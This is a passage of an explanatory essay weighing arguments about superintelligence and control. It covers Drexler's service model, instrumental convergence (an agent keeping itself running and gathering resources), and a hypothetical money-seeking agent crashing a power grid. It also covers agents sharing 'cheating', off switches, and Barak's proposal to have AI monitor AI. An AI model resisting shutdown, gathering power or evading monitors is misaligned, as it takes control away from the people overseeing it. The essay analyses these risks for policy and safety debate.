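They make two predictions that people could test. AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On forecasting, they think good teams are already close to the irreducible error, the uncertainty that nobody could remove. The Brier score, a standard measure in which lower is better, is the squared gap between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, then:

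expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

When a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22 (lower is better). Unlimited intelligence would improve the second forecaster's expected score by only 0.01.

But the irreducible error depends on what the forecaster knows. For example, of the candidates who seem to have a 70% chance, two-thirds might really have a 95% chance and the rest a 20% chance. A machine that could tell them apart would have an expected Brier score of about 0.085. Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes from tools and training, which will keep improving. That is a fair answer, but if the tools include a strong AI, the comparison is no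 longer between people and machines.

Most of their evidence for slow change concerns people trying to use AI for good purposes. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before an AI can make diagnoses, but a fraudster can use AI without anyone's approval. The same obstacles could therefore slow defenders more than attackers. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, and warns against slowing defensive capabilities.

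Organisations are also giving AI more access. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* describes systems moving from answering questions to taking actions, including in cyber operations. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up speeding the arrival of advanced AI and "giving more of oneself to it". Zvi quotes this in *Being Against Handoverism*, which discusses whether AI companies are in effect planning to let AIs take charge. He thinks most of their leaders know that people don't want this but have no better plan. Alexandr Wang of Meta says the industry shouldn't accept such a handover, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

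A capable system can gain access without breaking any rules. A manager who is happy with an agent's work gives it a bigger job, more data and a larger budget. After a few years, the company may have nobody left who can do that work. It could still legally switch the agent off, but it might have to stop trading if it did.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to the systems. The "should be" is advice, and if people follow it, a very clever machine may have little power. The two also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They are right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but this is reassuring only if institutions deny AI the access they currently have strong reasons to grant it.

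### Whether the less intelligent can stay in control

Geoffrey Hinton asked on BBC radio in December 2024 how many examples anyone knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He could think of only one, a baby controlling its mother, and he said it took a lot of evolution to make that possible.

There are other examples if small differences in intelligence count. Generals have directed physicists, and shareholders who couldn't design a bridge employ engineers to do it. Voters sometimes dismiss leaders who are cleverer than most of them. In each case, the people in control have laws, money or force behind them, and the cleverer people depend on the same society, but an AI might not need a salary or fear prison.

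The baby is a better example for optimists, because the gap in ability is enormous. But the mother looks after the baby because she cares about it, and the baby has no way to restrain her. Repeating this with AI would require solving alignment, which Narayanan and Kapoor hope to avoid having to do.

Hinton's generalisation also has less evidence behind it than it seems to. Humans dominate chimpanzees, tigers and cattle, but these examples all involve the same clever species, whose advantages include numbers, hands and thousands of years of culture. We have also failed to get rid of rats and mosquitoes. The pattern is a reason to worry about a machine far cleverer than people, but we can't work out the odds from it. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams. The Indian Express objects to such numbers because nobody has an empirical method for calculating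 them, but says precautions make sense anyway.

### Services without a single agent

K. Eric Drexler thinks people have mostly imagined the wrong kind of superintelligence. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which superhuman ability is spread across many systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a text, designing an engine part or developing a new service. Together these systems could do almost anything, but no single agent would be in charge. Drexler therefore accepts something close to the composition claim and still takes superintelligent ability seriously.

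The usual argument for danger includes instrumental convergence, the claim that an agent with almost any final goal has reasons to keep itself running, improve its abilities and gather resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and making it far more intelligent wouldn't change that. Gathering resources would be wasted effort, which developers can train a system to avoid.

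He also rejects the inference, sometimes drawn from decision theory, that any highly rational system must be pursuing some grand aim. It rests on a proof by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a single numerical score, called utility. But a machine that never does anything also meets the consistency conditions, as does one that acts only once. Nor does a group of rational agents have to maximise a shared score. A customer can ask one service for a plan and ask a rival service to find the plan's faults, which wouldn't be possible if the two were one agent.

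A single language-model call, which keeps no memory, fits Drexler's description quite well. But a scaffold can put a goal into the text of every call and save the results, so the whole system can pursue that goal for days. The second Fermat team worked towards one theorem for more than 28 hours in this way. So we can't infer that the whole system has no lasting aim just because each call is short.

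*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, argues that the report neglected foundation models, which are large models that can do many different tasks. The essay interprets the report as describing a world where developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Instead, one model now translates, writes programs and directs other agents. Drexler has since accepted that language models make general agents easier to build than he had thought, but he still considers such agents riskier than services and not obviously more useful.

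Competition also favours systems that need less supervision. If designing a product takes 200 decisions and a person spends ten minutes approving each one, approval alone takes about 33 hours. A rival that lets a lead agent make the decisions could finish the same afternoon. Drexler thinks competition gives companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions, as opposed to routine ones. He may be right about a company's overall direction, but many small delegated decisions can settle a strategy before anyone discusses it.

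Even without a lead agent, a group can behave like an agent with aims that none of its members has. Drexler says there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, and that researchers need to study how services might together develop risky agent-like behaviour. He also expects that some people will deliberately build agents with open-ended goals. His example is a system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might crash a power grid to profit from a bet against a company's shares.

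Drexler shows that superhuman ability doesn't have to come with a dangerous goal. His prediction that services would make general agents unnecessary looks weaker now that developers train models to plan and delegate. But proving Fermat's Last Theorem is still a bounded task that ends when Lean accepts the proof. The greater danger in his account is an agent with an open-ended job, such as making money.

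### Harm without superintelligence

AI can do serious damage without having ambitions. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that giving an unreliable system access and authority without sufficient oversight can be enough.

O'Reilly, the technology publisher, makes a related point about speed and volume, and says Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on it. A programmer who misunderstands an instruction might make six bad changes before a colleague notices an hour later. A swarm like Cursor's, making 1,000 changes a second, could make 3.6 million in that hour.

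Systems can also fail together even when each one works as intended. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which rival AI booking systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and other algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner. The paper's real examples include pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to destabilise American share prices.

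None of these is a catastrophe. Share prices largely recovered from the Flash Crash within the hour, and people can cook for themselves. An ordinary fault becomes catastrophic only if the damage spreads faster than people can respond and they can't undo it afterwards. That could happen with weapons, pathogens or a long failure of electricity and water supplies. People would have to connect AI to something very dangerous, but the AI wouldn't need to outperform every expert.

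People might also lose the ability to recover. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor cites the continued demand for radiologists as evidence that AI reshapes professions gradually. Trivedi and colleagues imagine hospitals that still employ radiologists but rely on AI diagnoses. Junior doctors learn from the AI's annotations, senior doctors lose practice, and both start to miss the errors that the AI misses. The AI then learns from their confirmations. Employment figures would stay high even though the people in charge could no longer tell when the AI was wrong.

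### How the two pictures differ

The single-agent and services pictures lead people to watch for different things:

| Question | Single agent with a lasting aim | Many bounded services |
|---|---|---|
| What would go wrong? | The agent pursues an aim that people don't share | Services interact badly, or people misuse them |
| What warning would people get? | Perhaps very little, if it performs well until it has enough power | Frequent small accidents |
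| Where is the single point of failure? | The agent's aim | Any model, supplier or network that many services share |
| Does stopping one part stop the whole? | Yes, if that part directs the rest | Usually not |

The services picture offers more hope of early warnings. Drexler expects harmful interactions between services to be routine, so that researchers gain experience before the stakes are very high. Developers could also monitor which services a system calls. A system that organises food production has good reason to call services for cooking and delivery, but not one for synthesising neurotoxins. However, small accidents are useful only if they resemble a large one, and engineers would learn little about a failing power grid from booking mix-ups.

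The risk of a single point of failure depends less on the number of services than on how different they are. Suppose 50 electricity companies each use control software with a 2% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the faults are independent, about one company a year has a failure, and all 50 will practically never fail in the same year. If the companies all use one model and share its faults, each still has one failure every 50 years on average, but all 50 fail together. Today's multi-agent systems often consist of copies of one model, so their agents can share the same faults even if they don't share a plan.

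Shared weights can also make a system easier to stop. If every call goes to a model on one company's computers, the company can stop the whole system by refusing further requests. This doesn't work once the weights are public and thousands of people run their own copies. Stopping a single agent may achieve little, because the others can take over its work and, if its cheating has already spread to them, will keep cheating. Stopping the lead agent should do more, provided no other agent can replace it.

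Stopping a service can be harmful when many people depend on it. The Indian Express asks whether people can withdraw a system's access and whether they can stop it. It also warns that a person who can't understand a system or step in quickly enough may be legally responsible for it without much control over it.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes using AI to monitor and control other AI, with the well-behaved systems staying ahead of the others. Zvi doubts this will work on the present path, because it requires a limit on the rate of progress and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. The monitors would also need to be different models from the systems they watch, or they might miss the same faults those systems miss.

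A reliable off switch helps most against a single agent, while varied suppliers and manual backups help most against failures that spread between services, so preparing for one risk doesn't fully prepare people for the other. A company running ten thousand copies of one model under a lead agent would need both kinds of protection.

### Whether the word distorts policy

Some critics think the most harmful thing about superintelligence so far is the talk about it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He points out that many of the loudest warnings come from people building the technology. He thinks the warnings make them look indispensable and help to justify enormous investments.

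O'Sullivan says researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, which is soon enough to attract money but far enough away to delay accountability. His main case study is OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity was dropped as soon as it conflicted with profit.

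Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect people whom AI already harms. Handheld devices direct Amazon warehouse workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators look at images of abuse to train filters, often for low pay. Yet a 2023 American executive order set its strictest requirements for the largest models, and Britain set up a taskforce focused on extreme risks.

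Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the story becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity", since an AI that could design a virus might also design a vaccine. But the two possibilities don't cancel out, because a later vaccine can't bring back people the virus has already killed, and a civilisation that has been destroyed can't learn from its mistake.

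A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but isn't evidence that it is false. ITWeb compares the AI industry to tobacco firms that worked to weaken public health measures, but those firms spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, while AI executives say theirs might be. The warnings also come from outside the companies. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes a community of hundreds of accomplished scientists who are worried, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. O'Sullivan might discount this account because Clark co-founded Anthropic, but many of the scientists' names are public.

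The political effects are also more mixed than O'Sullivan's account suggests. President Trump had revoked the American executive order in January 2025, nearly a year before the essay appeared. According to Common Dreams, Representative Yassamin Ansari cited the warnings in 2026 when she called for Congress to rein in AI companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. If executives were using the word "superintelligence" to avoid regulation, the tactic was no longer working reliably.

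O'Sullivan is more convincing when he says that superintelligence isn't inevitable and that engineers shouldn't decide alone whether to build it. He suggests, among other measures, requiring developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. People worried about superintelligence want much the same things. A legislature can pass both these measures and the separate laws needed to protect warehouse workers from the software that manages them.
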